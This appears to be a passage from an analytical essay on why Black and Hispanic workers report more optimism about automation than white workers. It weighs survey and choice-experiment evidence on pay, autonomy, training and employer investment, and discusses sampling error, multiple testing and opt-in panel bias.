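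The expectations data from the 1990s are harder to reconcile with this explanation. Dominitz and Manski also asked about burglary and health insurance. On average, Black men put their chance of a burglary in the next year at 33% and their chance of being without insurance at 25%, compared with 14% and 13% for white men. Among Black men, 18% gave job loss, burglary and lack of insurance each a chance of more than 20%, compared with 2% of white men. These answers don't suggest that Black men were generally optimistic. But the data are 30 years old and cover only the next year, and someone can expect a hard year and still think the next decade will be better. A survey would have to ask the same people about both periods to find out whether they think this way.

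**Distrust of managers** is another possible explanation. Someone who expects a supervisor to treat him unfairly may prefer to have a program set his schedule, or may think a measurable record of his work will protect him. The research on layoffs and promotions suggests that many Black workers have good reason for this distrust. Work Shift quotes Michael Collins of the nonprofit Jobs for the Future as saying that Black workers who improve their skills too often still don't advance into well-paid jobs.

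Armstrong and colleagues found that workers who trusted more or felt valued by their employer were more positive about automation, which is the opposite of what we would expect if distrust made people welcome it. Each additional point of trust went with a composite score 0.04 to 0.11 points higher, depending on the model, and workers who felt valued scored 0.09 to 0.13 points higher. Cao and Song found that the quality of workers' relationships with their supervisors had a negligible effect on the link between automation potential and insecurity.

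This doesn't quite rule out the explanation. The MIT questions measured a general willingness to trust, including trust in AI, and most of the respondents were white. A Black employee who distrusts his supervisor because of discrimination may react differently from a white employee who distrusts people in general. Armstrong and colleagues published no separate regressions by race, which could show whether this is the case.

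A lower starting level of job security best reconciles the MIT survey with the job-loss data. Someone in a precarious job can expect technology to make it more secure and still worry more than someone in a secure one. For example, a hotel clerk might think new booking software would cut her chance of losing her job this year from 25% to 20%, while an accountant thinks AI would raise his from 5% to 8%.

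Something similar seems to happen in Chinese factories. The study *Little to Lose* found that local workers there were more anxious about automation than migrants, who have less protection under local labor regulations. In interviews, workers talked more about lower risks of injury, less monotonous work and better products than about wages and employment.

The comparison with the United States is imperfect. The study's full title refers to "exit options", meaning how easily workers can go elsewhere, and a migrant who can easily find another factory job has less to fear from losing the current one. Black Americans have had more trouble than white Americans finding new work after a layoff, which should make them more anxious.

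The starting-point explanation also predicts that insecure workers of any race will be more optimistic about automation. Black and Hispanic workers without college were more optimistic about job security than those with it, but white workers hardly differed by education. Contrary to the prediction, satisfied workers were more positive. Net scores for job security were also higher in the countries that Armstrong and colleagues classify as having strong safety nets (France 9, Germany 11, Italy 14, Spain 20) than in Australia and Britain (1 each) or the United States (−5). This is weak evidence because countries differ in many other ways, and the link between strong safety nets and the composite score disappeared once the researchers controlled for workers' characteristics.

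Pollsters could test the starting-point explanation directly by asking people for their percent chance of losing their job within five years, and then for the same chance if their employer adopted no new technology. The explanation would gain support if Black and Hispanic workers gave higher figures than white workers to both questions, but a lower figure with new technology than without it.

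## What pay, autonomy and advancement are worth to different workers

Ratings are weak evidence of what workers value, because someone can call pay, autonomy and advancement all "extremely important" without having to choose among them. Some people also use the top of a scale more readily than others, so a group can appear to care more about everything. The MIT importance ratings have these weaknesses even if one reads their column headings correctly.

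Researchers can get around the problem by asking workers either to rank the features of a job or to choose between two jobs, where the one with better conditions may pay less.

### Ranking the features of a job

The General Social Survey has asked people to rank five features of a job: high income, job security, chances for advancement, short hours, and work that feels important and gives a sense of accomplishment. In *Changing Work Values in the United States, 1973–2006*, Kalleberg and Marsden (2013) found that accomplishment ranked highest throughout the period, but income and security generally moved up. They suggest that workers gave these more priority because their jobs and finances had become less secure. *Work Values in the United States* (Kalleberg and Marsden, 2019) found that work values differed more consistently between historical periods than between age groups or generations.

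Ranking the five features prevents people from rating them all highly. The ranks always add up to 15, so if one group places income half a place higher than another group does, it must place the other four features lower by half a place in total. A group that ranks accomplishment lower may therefore care about it just as much as other groups do, but need the money more.

Earlier studies found that Black workers put more value on extrinsic rewards, such as pay, and white workers on intrinsic ones, such as interesting work. Kashefi (2011), in *Structure and/or Culture*, found that these differences had persisted for decades. But when Kashefi took workers' occupational context into account, three of the four sets of values studied no longer differed significantly by race. This suggests that much of the difference comes from the jobs people have, although people also choose jobs partly for what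 they value.

### How a choice experiment works

A ranking shows the order of a worker's priorities but not how much more one matters than another. Two people may both rank income first and autonomy second, but one would give up 1% of her pay for more autonomy and the other 15%. Choice experiments measure this amount, which economists call *willingness to pay*.

Suppose Ann, the payroll clerk from the earlier example, can choose between two otherwise identical jobs. One pays $20 an hour and has well-defined tasks. The other pays $19 and lets her decide how to do her work. Her choice shows whether control over her work is worth at least $1 an hour to her.

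One choice gives only an upper or lower limit, so researchers vary the wages at random and put the question to many people. With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Pay in the job with control | Pay in the job without control | Share choosing control |
|---|---|---|
| $20.00 | $20.00 | 60% |
| $19.22 | $20.00 | 50% |
| $18.00 | $20.00 | 34% |

The group splits evenly when control costs 78 cents an hour, so its willingness to pay is 3.9% of the wage. Researchers usually estimate this point by fitting a curve to all the choices:

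share choosing control = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(β + δ × ln(wage with control / wage without)))

Here β measures how much control attracts people and δ how much pay does. The table uses β = 0.4 and δ = 10. Setting the share to one half gives

willingness to pay = 1 − *e*^(−β/δ) = 1 − *e*^(−0.04) = 3.9%

A group can be willing to give up only a little pay for control over its work because it cares little about control or because it cares a lot about pay. A single estimate can't show which reason applies, but estimates for several working conditions can help.

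### Control over tasks, schedules and training

*The Value of Working Conditions in the United States* (Maestas, Mullen and colleagues, 2019) reports the broadest American experiment. In the winter of 2015–16, the researchers showed 1,815 employed people aged 25 to 71 ten pairs of hypothetical jobs each. They based eight of the ten pairs on the respondent's own job to make the offers seem realistic. The jobs in each pair differed only in the wage and two other features, which varied at random. Every wage was within 25% of the respondent's current one.

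The estimates come from the 2019 working paper and are percentages of the wage. The estimates in the journal version, Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2023), may differ slightly. The last column shows the value of moving from the worst job to the best one on all nine conditions in the experiment, which also included paid leave, physical demands and working from home.

| Group | Choosing how to do the work | Setting one's own schedule | Training opportunities | Worst job to best job |
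|---|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 3.8 | 9.0 | 5.1 | 56.1 |
| White | 4.8 | 10.2 | 4.9 | 57.6 |
| Non-white | −0.6 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 50.5 |
| High school or less | 0.9 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 52.0 |
| Some college | 4.0 | 7.7 | 5.1 | 54.6 |
| College degree | 5.8 | 10.5 | 6.2 | 60.1 |

The clearest difference by education in the table is in how much workers value control over their tasks. Graduates would give up nearly 6% of their pay for it, while workers with a high school education or less would give up about 1%, which is not distinguishable from zero. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups is about 4 points. Graduates also valued schedules and training more, but only by about 2 points, which could be due to chance because the least educated group had just 236 people. The result on task control supports the shifted reading of the MIT appendix, in which autonomy was important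 to more graduates than non-graduates.

White workers valued control over their tasks and schedules more than non-white workers did, by 5 and 6 points respectively, with margins of error of about 3 points. Non-white workers valued training slightly more, but the difference could be due to chance. Because white workers earned more, training was worth nearly the same in dollars to both groups, about $1.50 an hour at each group's average wage.

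Maestas and colleagues published no separate estimates for Black or Hispanic workers, or for groups defined by both race and education. Because of the sample size, they combined Black, Asian, American Indian and other respondents into one non-white group of 399. The white group included Latinos who identified as white. If half of the non-white group were Black, the margin of error on the value of autonomy to Black workers would be about 4 points, as large as the average value.

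The racial differences don't seem to come from education, sex or age. Holding these constant, Maestas and colleagues found that the gap between white and non-white workers was 0.132 log points (about 12%) in wages alone, and 0.181 (about 17%) when they added the value each person put on their working conditions. When they applied the same valuations to everyone, the gap was 0.130. The gap therefore widened because non-white workers put a lower value on the conditions they had. The calculation did not hold occupation constant.

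The experiment covers only part of what the MIT researchers asked about. It had no option for job security. It also had none for promotion, so training stands in for upward mobility.

### Schedules at a call center

People might choose differently when a real job is at stake. Mas and Pallais (2017) tested this in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements* by advertising telephone interviewing jobs in 68 metropolitan areas. Each applicant chose between a standard job, on site from nine to five on weekdays, and one alternative. The higher-paying job offered $16 or $19 an hour, and the other paid up to $5 less. Applicants knew their choice would not affect whether they got hired.

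The average applicant would give up about 3% of pay to set their own schedule, 8% to work from home, and 20% to avoid a job in which the employer set their hours a week ahead. About 60% of applicants put no value on setting their own schedule. They objected to employer-set hours mostly because they disliked working evenings and weekends.

Respondents in the experiment by Maestas and colleagues valued setting their own schedule three times as much as the call center applicants did, probably because the two groups were offered different alternatives. The respondents compared it with a schedule set by a manager, which could include evenings and weekends, while the applicants compared it with regular office hours.

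Many applicants weren't paying attention. When one job was clearly better and also paid $5 more, 14.5% still chose the other. If inattentive people pick at random, about as many must have chosen the better job by luck, so up to 29% weren't reading carefully. Mas and Pallais corrected for this with the formula

corrected share = (observed share − 0.145) / (1 − 2 × 0.145)

The correction lowers an observed share of 30% to 22%, for example, and leaves 50% unchanged. It therefore hardly affects the average value, but it changes estimates of how many people feel strongly.

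Mas and Pallais also gave a nationally representative sample similar choices and found similar average values for setting one's own schedule (2.5%) and working from home (10%). Avoiding employer-set hours was worth more, at 29%.

Willingness to accept lower pay for a more convenient job did not differ significantly or consistently by ethnicity or education, or by family income in the national survey. This is the best available evidence on Black workers, who made up 34% of the applicants in the main experiment. When the more convenient job paid less, about 44% of applicants chose it. Black applicants were 0.1 percentage points more likely than white applicants to choose it, and Hispanic applicants were 0.2 points less likely. Graduates were 2.4 points more likely to choose it than applicants who had not attended college.

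The margin of error on the difference between Black and white applicants is about 6 points. Random answers also make real differences look smaller, so a true gap of 8 points would appear as about 6. The experiment therefore rules out a large racial difference but not a modest one. It also covers only when and where people work, not control over tasks or chances to advance.

### Do some groups care more about pay?

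Maestas and colleagues' results are weak evidence that non-white and less educated workers care more about pay. These workers would give up less pay for better conditions overall, but the racial gap of 7 points is about as large as its margin of error, and the 8-point gap between workers with a high school education or less and graduates is within its margin.

If non-white workers differed from white workers only in caring more about pay, δ would be higher and the value of every working condition would shrink by about the same proportion, which the overall figures put at 18%. Setting one's own schedule would then be worth 8.4% of pay to non-white workers, but the actual figure is 4.0%. Control over tasks would be worth about 4%, compared with an actual −0.6%, and training would also be worth about 4%, compared with an actual 6.2%. Chance could explain only the difference for training.

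The figures for leave don't support the claim either. Ten days of paid leave were worth 16% of pay to non-white workers and 17% to white workers. Workers with a high school education or less valued it at 18%, slightly more than graduates did. These groups were willing to give up a lot of pay for time off, but not for control over how they worked.

White workers would give up 7.5% of their pay to have a manager judge them on their own performance instead of their team's, while non-white workers put almost no value on this (1.1%). The distrust of managers discussed earlier might partly explain the difference, but the experiment had no question about trust, and the explanation may not apply equally to all the groups the researchers combined.

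### Valuing something or lacking it

Even when workers really do differ in how much they care about pay, the reason may be their incomes rather than their tastes. Suppose Ben earns $12 an hour, Carla earns $40, and they would make the same choices if they had the same income. Ben needs the money for rent, so he turns down a pay cut that Carla would accept for more interesting work. In a survey, Ben would put more weight on pay than Carla would, but only because he earns less.

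Maestas and colleagues found that higher-paid workers valued working conditions more, relative to their pay. Moving from the worst job to the best was worth 48% of pay to workers earning $12.50 an hour or less and 61% to those earning over $38. Control over tasks was worth 2.6% of pay to the lowest-paid group and 6.0% to the highest. Non-white workers earned about $24 an hour on average and white workers $31, while workers without a degree earned $25 and graduates $38. Lower pay could therefore explain some of the differences by race and education.

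Differences in pay probably don't explain all of the racial gap. Workers earning between $17 and $25 would give up 9.5% of their pay to set their own schedule, and even the lowest-paid group would give up 6.9%, while non-white workers would give up only 4.0%.

Workers who lack a job condition other than pay don't seem to value it more than workers who have it. Maestas and colleagues found that workers who could already adjust their schedules valued this at 10.6% of pay, about 4 percentage points more than those who couldn't. Mas and Pallais found the same pattern for working from home, which people with a formal arrangement valued at 19% and everyone else at 9%. Non-white workers and workers without a degree had less control over their schedules than white workers and graduates, but they didn't value it more.

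This could be because people look for jobs that offer what they want, or because they get used to what they have. Either would hide any tendency for people to want what they lack. Maestas and colleagues followed up three years later. Among people who had training opportunities in 2015, those who still had them in 2018 had valued them at 7.3% of pay, compared with 1.9% for those who had lost them. Among people who had none in 2015, those who later gained them had valued them only slightly more than those who didn't (4.2% and 3.5%). Workers without good conditions may be unable to get them however much they want them, though the groups are too small to be sure.

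Income and security have moved up in the rankings since the 1970s as work became less secure, which fits the idea that people stress what they lack. Larner (2007), in *The American Worker in Transition*, describes earlier research that argued the opposite, that workers turned to more attainable rewards when traditional ones became scarce. The rise of income and security counts against that theory, but the rankings are national averages and many other things changed over the same decades.

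Comparing Black and white workers with the same wages, savings and occupation would help to separate preference from financial need. A better test would be to give a large sum to a randomly chosen half of a group of low-paid workers, then offer everyone the same pairs of jobs. If the recipients gave up more pay for autonomy and training than the others did, their earlier focus on pay would have been at least partly due to need. If the money also narrowed the gap between Black and white workers, need would explain part of the racial difference. The sample would have to be much larger than in existing experiments. With about 1,500 Black workers, the margin of error on what autonomy is worth to them would be roughly 1.5 points.

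## What employers provide, and whether it changes attitudes

In the choice experiment by Maestas and colleagues, workers with little education valued training only slightly less than graduates did, and non-white workers valued it at least as much as white workers did. Yet employers train graduates far more than workers with little education. What employers provide seems to differ less by race than by education, at least according to workers' reports.

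### Training, promotion and control over work

Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2025) has the most detailed figures. Working with the nonprofit Jobs for the Future (JFF) and other partners, Gallup surveyed a random sample of 18,429 working adults by web and mail in January and February 2025. The results below are for the 15,968 who were employees, not contractors or self-employed. They include 1,792 Black and 2,176 Hispanic employees, about four times as many as in the MIT–Ipsos survey.

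| Employees who report (%) | High school or less | Some college | Associate degree | Bachelor's degree | Graduate degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training in new skills, offered or paid for by the employer | 32 | 40 | 43 | 52 | 59 |
| On-the-job training in how to do their tasks | 50 | 56 | 60 | 61 | 62 |
| Mentorship on advancing their career | 20 | 23 | 22 | 35 | 39 |
| Opportunities for promotion | 57 | 61 | 63 | 68 | 67 |
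| Freedom to decide how to do their work | 64 | 67 | 66 | 76 | 81 |
| Less influence over new technology than they should have | 53 | 55 | 57 | 55 | 55 |

The first three rows cover the previous 12 months. The gap between the least and most educated employees is 27 points for training in new skills but only 12 points for training in their current tasks. This matters for automation because someone whose tasks are disappearing needs new skills more than practice at the old ones. Among the least educated employees, 14% answered that employer-provided training was "not applicable" to them, compared with 4% of the most educated. Leaving out everyone who gave this answer narrows the 27-point gap only to 24 points.

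Opportunities for **promotion** depend more on the size of the employer than on education. Of employees at organizations with at least 1,000 people, 74% reported opportunities for promotion, compared with 33% at those with fewer than 10. Race made almost no difference, with 65% of Asian, 64% of Hispanic, 63% of Black and 62% of white employees reporting them. Black employees have less education on average, but adjusting for this would probably raise their figure by only about one percentage point.

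Equal opportunities in this sense may not lead to equal promotion. Gallup asked whether the organization provides opportunities, and a Black employee could truthfully say yes about a company that promotes white colleagues faster. The groups did differ on pay, with 62% of white employees agreeing that they were paid fairly, compared with 53% of both Black and Hispanic employees. Bonuses are probably not the main reason for this gap. In the MIT–Ipsos survey, 17% to 25% of each group reported frequent bonuses, assuming the columns are shifted.

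For the last row of the table, Gallup asked employees how much influence they had over new technology and how much they should have, then counted those who had less than they should. Employees with a high school education could have much less influence than graduates and still show the same gap, because they think they should have less.

These figures all come from workers, and employers' records might differ. A worker may forget a compulsory online course or count an afternoon spent watching a colleague as training. Gallup also asked whether workers had taken part in training, so someone who turned down a course counts the same as someone who was never offered one. Interest in training seems similar across racial groups, at least, since about 70% of white, Black and Hispanic workers told the Joint Center they were interested in employer-provided training.

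### AI training and consultation

JFF commissioned a separate survey about AI, which the research company AudienceNet ran from November 28 to December 8, 2025. The survey covered 3,020 people aged 16 and over. It had extra respondents from several groups, including people of color and people without a four-year degree, and the results were weighted so that each of these groups counted in proportion to its share of the population.

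JFF's *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing, and Employers Aren't Preparing Employees* (2026) reports that only 36% of workers had the training and resources they needed to use AI in their jobs, down from 45% a year earlier. The figure seems to measure how prepared workers felt, because a chart in JFF's *AI Is Getting Real, But the Real Work Is Still Ahead* (2026) shows the same percentages feeling somewhat or very prepared to use AI, 36% in 2025 and 45% in 2024. If this is the same question, a worker who felt prepared after learning only from YouTube would count as having enough training. Most of the fall was matched by a rise in neutral answers, from 35% to 40%, while the share who felt unprepared rose from 21% to 24%.

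JFF's figures on AI training by education are inconsistent. JFF reports that 31% of workers without a four-year degree had received AI training at work, compared with 37% of all workers. But it also reports 34% for women without a degree and 42% for men without one, and the combined figure can't be lower than both. The 31% may be a mistake, since it was also the share of all workers whose employers offered AI training in 2024. In that case, workers without a degree may have received about as much AI training as everyone else. That would be a little surprising given Gallup's figures on training in general, but the JFF survey isn't enough to determine whether it's true.

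The figures on consultation, by contrast, are consistent. More than half of workers (56%) said their employer had never consulted them about how AI tools are used in their work. The 43% who had been consulted include 24% who were actively involved in discussions and 19% who had given feedback when asked. People of color were more likely than average to say they had been consulted (51%), and people without a four-year degree were less likely (36%). For the total to be 43%, the figure for white workers must have been about 38% to 40%.

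Employers may simply consult the people who use AI, and JFF found that people of color were much more likely to use it. JFF's sample may also include an unusually high share of AI users. In its survey, 38% of workers used AI at work, while the Federal Reserve's *Employment and Job Quality* reports that one in four had used generative AI for their job in the previous month. The two surveys asked different questions, but a sample with too many AI users would overstate how often employers train and consult people.

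Workers who use AI also tend to have better jobs. Gallup repeated its job quality survey with 17,874 workers in early 2026 (Peck, 2026, *A majority of Americans have low-quality jobs*). Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) found that 52% of employees who used AI at least weekly had jobs that met its standards for pay, safety, development, influence and schedules, compared with 32% of those who never used it. Employers who train only their current AI users would therefore mostly be training people who already have good jobs.

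### The Alpha experiment

The MIT–Ipsos survey included an experiment on whether employers can change attitudes to automation. Armstrong and colleagues randomly divided workers in all nine countries into three groups of about 3,000. Everyone read that their employer was about to introduce a new technology, which the researchers call Alpha, and that it would help them do their core work faster and more reliably.

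They then read four comments from an imaginary company message board. One employee feared job cuts, another thought the company might grow and hire, a third claimed to know the job better than management did, and a fourth wanted the technology to take over only the disliked fifth of the job. The comments were identical for everyone, but the employer's plans were not:

- **Control group:** the employer had already planned how to introduce the technology and would release more details soon.
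- **Input group:** the employer wanted feedback. Managers would ask each employee how the technology could improve their job and build the answers into the plan.
- **Bonus group:** the employer would set up a bonus system based on individual efficiency. Employees who used the technology to become more efficient could earn a higher bonus.

Finally, the workers rated how Alpha would affect various aspects of their job. The control group's average was 3.20 on the five-point scale, slightly above neutral. The bonus raised it by 0.05, with a margin of error of about 0.04. The average was 0.03 lower among workers promised input, a difference that could be due to chance.

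An increase of 0.05 is tiny, equivalent to one worker in 20 moving up one point on every question while the other 19 kept the same answers. Individual scores had a standard deviation of about 0.76, so the bonus raised the average by 7% of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen worker from the bonus group would be more optimistic than one from the control group about 52 times in 100.

The bonus also made workers more likely to expect Alpha to benefit their **job security**, although the offer didn't mention job security. The bonus raised the log-odds of expecting this benefit by 0.12, which is an increase from about 27% of workers in the control group to between 29% and 30%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that workers may see a bonus as a sign that the company is growing or in good financial health. Workers may also expect the bonus to make them perform better, and so be safer in their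 jobs.

The researchers describe the bonus as the only difference between the bonus and control groups. But in the printed texts, only the control group read that the employer had already made a plan, which might have made some people less optimistic. This difference in wording probably doesn't explain the bonus effect, because the input group didn't read that sentence either and was no more optimistic than the control group.

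### Why the promise of input had no effect

The result for worker input is surprising because earlier research in sociology and management argued that workers fare better with technology when they have a say in how employers introduce it. The sample was large enough to rule out all but a trivial benefit from reading the promise of input, since the top of the margin of error is only about 0.01.

But participants only read about having input, which is very different from having it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have thought the offer insignificant. If Ann, the payroll clerk, had filled in three staff surveys about new software and never seen anything change, she would have no reason to take a fourth seriously, even if she would love a real say. The bonus was also hypothetical, but people know what a bonus is worth, while the value of giving feedback depends on whether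 anyone acts on it.

The researchers' other explanation is that only some workers care about having input. If so, those who valued autonomy should have responded better to the promise than those who didn't, but the published regressions show no sign of this. Armstrong and colleagues ran one regression on the control and input groups and another on the control and bonus groups. The link between valuing autonomy and optimism about Alpha was nearly the same in both (−0.02 and −0.03). Valuing autonomy in general isn't the same as wanting a say over technology, so this is only a rough test.

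The same comparison gives a clearer result for **pay**. Valuing pay had a coefficient of −0.02 in the regression with the input group and 0.05 in the regression with the bonus group. Both regressions include the same control group, which makes up about half of each sample, so the difference between the input and bonus groups must be about twice the 0.07 gap between the coefficients, or 0.14. If reading about input had the same effect whether or not people valued pay, the bonus made those who valued it about 0.1 more optimistic and had no effect on the rest.

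The paper doesn't break down the experiment's results by race or education, and such a breakdown wouldn't reveal much. Each group would have included only about 150 Black Americans, so the margin of error on the effect of the bonus among them would be about 0.17, more than three times the average effect.

### Which employer investments go with optimism

The survey also shows whether workers who already receive more from their employers are more optimistic about automation. The table gives the results from the regressions with the most controls. The first two columns of figures show the difference in the composite score, and the last two show the change in the odds of expecting automation to benefit their job security.

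| Worker's report | Composite, US | Composite, nine countries | Job security odds, US | Job security odds, nine countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feels valued by employer | 0.10* | 0.09* | × 1.34* | × 1.19* |
| Employer invests in productivity | 0.08* | 0.08* | × 1.14 | × 1.34* |
| Employer invests in safety and comfort | 0.08* | 0.08* | × 1.09 | × 1.14* |
| Employer invests in upward mobility | 0.05 | 0.06* | × 1.13 | × 1.14* |
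| Employer invests in pay | 0.00 | 0.02 | × 1.06 | × 1.13 |
| Employer invests in autonomy | −0.01 | −0.02 | × 0.87 | × 0.83* |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Workers who felt valued, or whose employers invested in their safety and comfort, were more optimistic overall. Investment in pay and autonomy had no clear link to the composite score. Across the nine countries, workers whose employers often gave them additional control were less likely to expect automation to benefit their job security. They may have more to lose if a machine starts deciding how they do their work, but the survey had no question about this.

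The survey question covered bonuses for good performance in general, while the bonus in the experiment depended on using the new technology. This difference may explain why the survey's lack of a link for pay seems to contradict the experiment. A salesperson who earns commission every month, for example, has no particular reason to like new software. Armstrong and colleagues write that they have rarely seen employers offer bonuses tied to new technology.

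The regressions may also understate the effects of bonuses and autonomy, because they control for two likely mediators, how satisfied and how valued workers feel. But the positive links could just as easily overstate the effect of investment, because optimistic people may judge their employers more generously, and employers who treat people well may also choose better technology. Armstrong and colleagues describe two factories where these influences are hard to separate. At a cutting-tool manufacturer in New Hampshire, automation came with new roles that needed more skill and paid more, and one worker went from never having seen a robot to teaching colleagues to use them. At an aerospace manufacturer in Ohio, management named its robot to make it more welcome, but workers did not embrace it. They had less to gain than the New Hampshire workers, but their robot also stopped often, and they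 could load and unload parts faster than it could.

### Would more investment narrow the gaps?

Even if investment makes workers more optimistic, it would narrow a gap between groups only if the less optimistic group received more of it than before or responded to it more strongly.

Employers would have to train another 20 in every 100 employees with a high school education or less to match the share of those with a bachelor's degree who get employer-paid training. If each newly trained employee became 0.05 points more optimistic, as the US figure for upward mobility suggests, the less educated group's average would rise by 0.01 points. Less educated workers are already slightly more optimistic about job security, so a rise there would widen the gap.

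Workers of different races report much more similar treatment, at least on promotion and respect. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 46% of Black and Hispanic employees and 47% of white employees strongly agreed that they were treated with respect. If being treated with respect is a fair guide to feeling valued, then feeling valued can't explain why Black and Hispanic workers in the MIT survey were so much more optimistic.

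Offering everyone a bonus probably wouldn't bring the racial groups closer together either. The bonus seems to have worked mainly on people who valued pay, and under the shifted headings, such people were about equally common in every group. A bonus might even widen the gap, because the extra money could matter more to Black and Hispanic employees. In Gallup's survey, 39% of Black and 38% of Hispanic employees were just getting by or finding it difficult to get by, compared with 26% of white employees. Among workers without college, Black workers were about 0.13 points ahead of white workers on the five-point scale. Offering the bonus only to white workers would be illegal and unfair, and it would still close less than half of that gap.

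## How far the group comparisons can be trusted

The racial comparisons in the MIT–Ipsos survey depend on answers from 447 Black and 574 Hispanic workers. Their optimism about job security may be real, but it could also come from sampling chance, an unusual panel, differences in how the groups answer surveys, or the way the researchers worded the questions and defined the groups. Calculation can settle some of these doubts, but others would need new data.

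### The margin of error on a net score

A net score is the difference between two percentages from the same group, so it needs its own formula. If *p* is the share of positive answers, *q* the share of negative ones and *n* the number of workers,

standard error = √((*p* + *q* − (*p* − *q*)²) / *n*)

In effect, each worker scores +1 for a positive answer, 0 for a neutral one and −1 for a negative one. The net score is the average of these scores, and the formula gives the uncertainty of that average.

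In the nine-country totals that Armstrong and colleagues published, about 57% of answers on job security were not neutral. Using that share for every group, the standard error is 4.6 points for Black workers without college and 1.9 for white workers without college. For the gap between them it is

√(4.6² + 1.9²) = 5.0

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 10 points on a gap of 22.

Weighting widens the margin of error because estimates become less precise when some respondents count more than others. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If 50 out of 100 respondents count double, this is 150² / 250 = 90, so the weighted sample is as precise as 90 unweighted answers. Armstrong and colleagues give no design effect for their survey. The October 2023 Ipsos preview poll had a design effect of 1.18, which would make every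 margin 9% wider.

| Gap in job security | Size (points) | Margin before weighting | Margin with a design effect of 1.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white, no college | 22 | 9.7 | 10.6 |
| Hispanic and white, no college | 23 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Black and white, college | 12 | 11.4 | 12.4 |
| Hispanic and white, college | 10 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| No college and college, Black | 11 | 14.1 | 15.3 |
| No college and college, Hispanic | 14 | 12.9 | 14.0 |
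| No college and college, white | 1 | 5.0 | 5.5 |

The racial gaps among workers without college are reliable. Chance could explain the 22-point gap only if the design effect exceeded 5. After weighting, neither racial gap among graduates is larger than its margin of error, although the gap for the two groups combined still is. Black graduates may also have given fewer neutral answers than the 57% figure implies, which would widen their margin of error by about a point.

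The education results are less certain. The 11-point difference between Black workers with and without college is smaller than its margin of error, and the difference among Hispanic workers is about equal to its margin. Combining Black and Hispanic workers gives a clearer education gap of 12.6 points, compared with 1 point among white workers. But the difference between those two gaps, 11.6 points, is just within its margin of 11.7, so education may not matter more for Black and Hispanic workers than for white workers. The overall education gap, adjusted for racial mix, is 3.7 points with a margin of 4.7, so it could also be due to chance.

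Larger samples would make the group comparisons more reliable. A margin of error of 5 points on one group's net score requires about 900 respondents in that group, or just over 1,000 allowing for weighting. The smallest group in the survey has 113.

### Testing forty net scores

The table of race and education in the paper by Armstrong and colleagues contains forty net scores, for eight groups and five aspects of the job. Suppose that no group really differed from the rest, and someone tested all forty at the usual 5% level. On average, two would look significant anyway. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be

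1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the same people rated all five aspects and their answers tend to move together.

The strict Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. With forty tests, a gap must exceed 3.23 standard errors instead of 1.96 to be significant. The next table shows how far Black and Hispanic workers scored above white workers with the same education. One asterisk marks gaps that exceed only the ordinary margin, and two mark gaps that also exceed the corrected one. Both margins allow for a design effect of 1.18 and use the nine-country share of neutral answers for each aspect.

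| Group | Job security | Pay | Autonomy | Upward mobility | Safety and comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, no college | 22\*\* | 15\* | 11\* | 9 | 8 |
| Hispanic, no college | 23\*\* | 22\*\* | 20\*\* | 8 | 4 |
| Black, college | 12 | 12\* | 4 | 3 | 16\* |
| Hispanic, college | 10 | 8 | 5 | −4 | 1 |

Eight of the twenty gaps are larger than the usual margin of error, though two only barely. Chance alone would produce about one that large. Chance therefore can't explain the overall pattern, but it could explain several of the individual gaps, including all of those among graduates.

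Armstrong and colleagues had no hypothesis about race and noticed the result afterwards, a problem the correction doesn't remove. When people pick out the most striking gap in a large table, its size is usually partly due to chance, so a new survey would probably find a smaller one. The best check would be for researchers to state in advance that they expect Black and Hispanic workers without college to be more optimistic about job security, and then survey a new sample.

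### How pollsters find their respondents

None of these margins of error accounts for bias in the sample. Online pollsters recruit in two main ways. For a probability-based panel, they draw addresses or telephone numbers at random and invite the people they reach. For an opt-in sample, they take volunteers from advertisements, reward websites and panels that anyone can join. Opt-in samples are cheaper, especially for small groups, but they attract what pollsters call bogus respondents, who click through surveys for the reward without trying to answer truthfully.

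Many people who give bogus answers in opt-in surveys claim to be Hispanic. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* describes a 2022 experiment in which 24% of opt-in respondents who said they were Hispanic also said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, compared with 2% of everyone else. Pew's researchers attribute the gap to false claims of Hispanic ethnicity, not to carelessness among Hispanic people. Surveys often ask about Hispanic ethnicity with a yes/no question, so someone who answers yes to everything is recorded as Hispanic. Claiming to belong to a sought-after group may also help a person qualify for more surveys.

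For *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023), Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 adults from three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels in the summer of 2021. It then checked their answers against reliable figures on 25 subjects, such as union membership and government benefits. In the opt-in samples, the average error was 5.8 percentage points for white adults, 7.2 for Black adults and 10.8 for Hispanic adults. In the probability-based panels, it was 3.6 to 3.8 points for Black adults, Hispanic adults and people with no more than a high school education, and at most 2.6 for most other groups.

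Errors of this kind could distort a net score badly. In the opt-in samples, 19% of supposedly Hispanic respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions. If 19% of a group whose true net score was −8 chose the positive answer regardless of their views, the group's score would be about 12, close to the 15 for Hispanic workers without college. In the probability-based panels the share was 2%, which would raise the score by only 2 points.

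The kind of panel Ipsos used in January 2024 therefore matters a great deal. Armstrong and colleagues call their survey representative but don't name the panel. It was most likely KnowledgePanel, a probability-based panel that Ipsos recruits from random postal addresses. Ipsos gives households without internet access a tablet and a connection so they can take part. It used KnowledgePanel for the preview poll three months earlier. It also used KnowledgePanel for the American part of a 17-country survey it ran for Google in late 2023 (Ipsos, 2024), while respondents elsewhere came from other online panels and river sampling, which recruits people while they are browsing the web. The four education levels in the MIT data also match the ones Ipsos used to weight the preview.

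If this is right, bogus respondents explain very little. The results for Black workers also suggest this, because bogus respondents mostly pose as Hispanic or young, yet the gap between Black and white workers is as large as the gap between Hispanic and white workers. The type of panel also wouldn't explain why Black workers were more worried than white workers in June 2026, since Ipsos used KnowledgePanel for that poll too.

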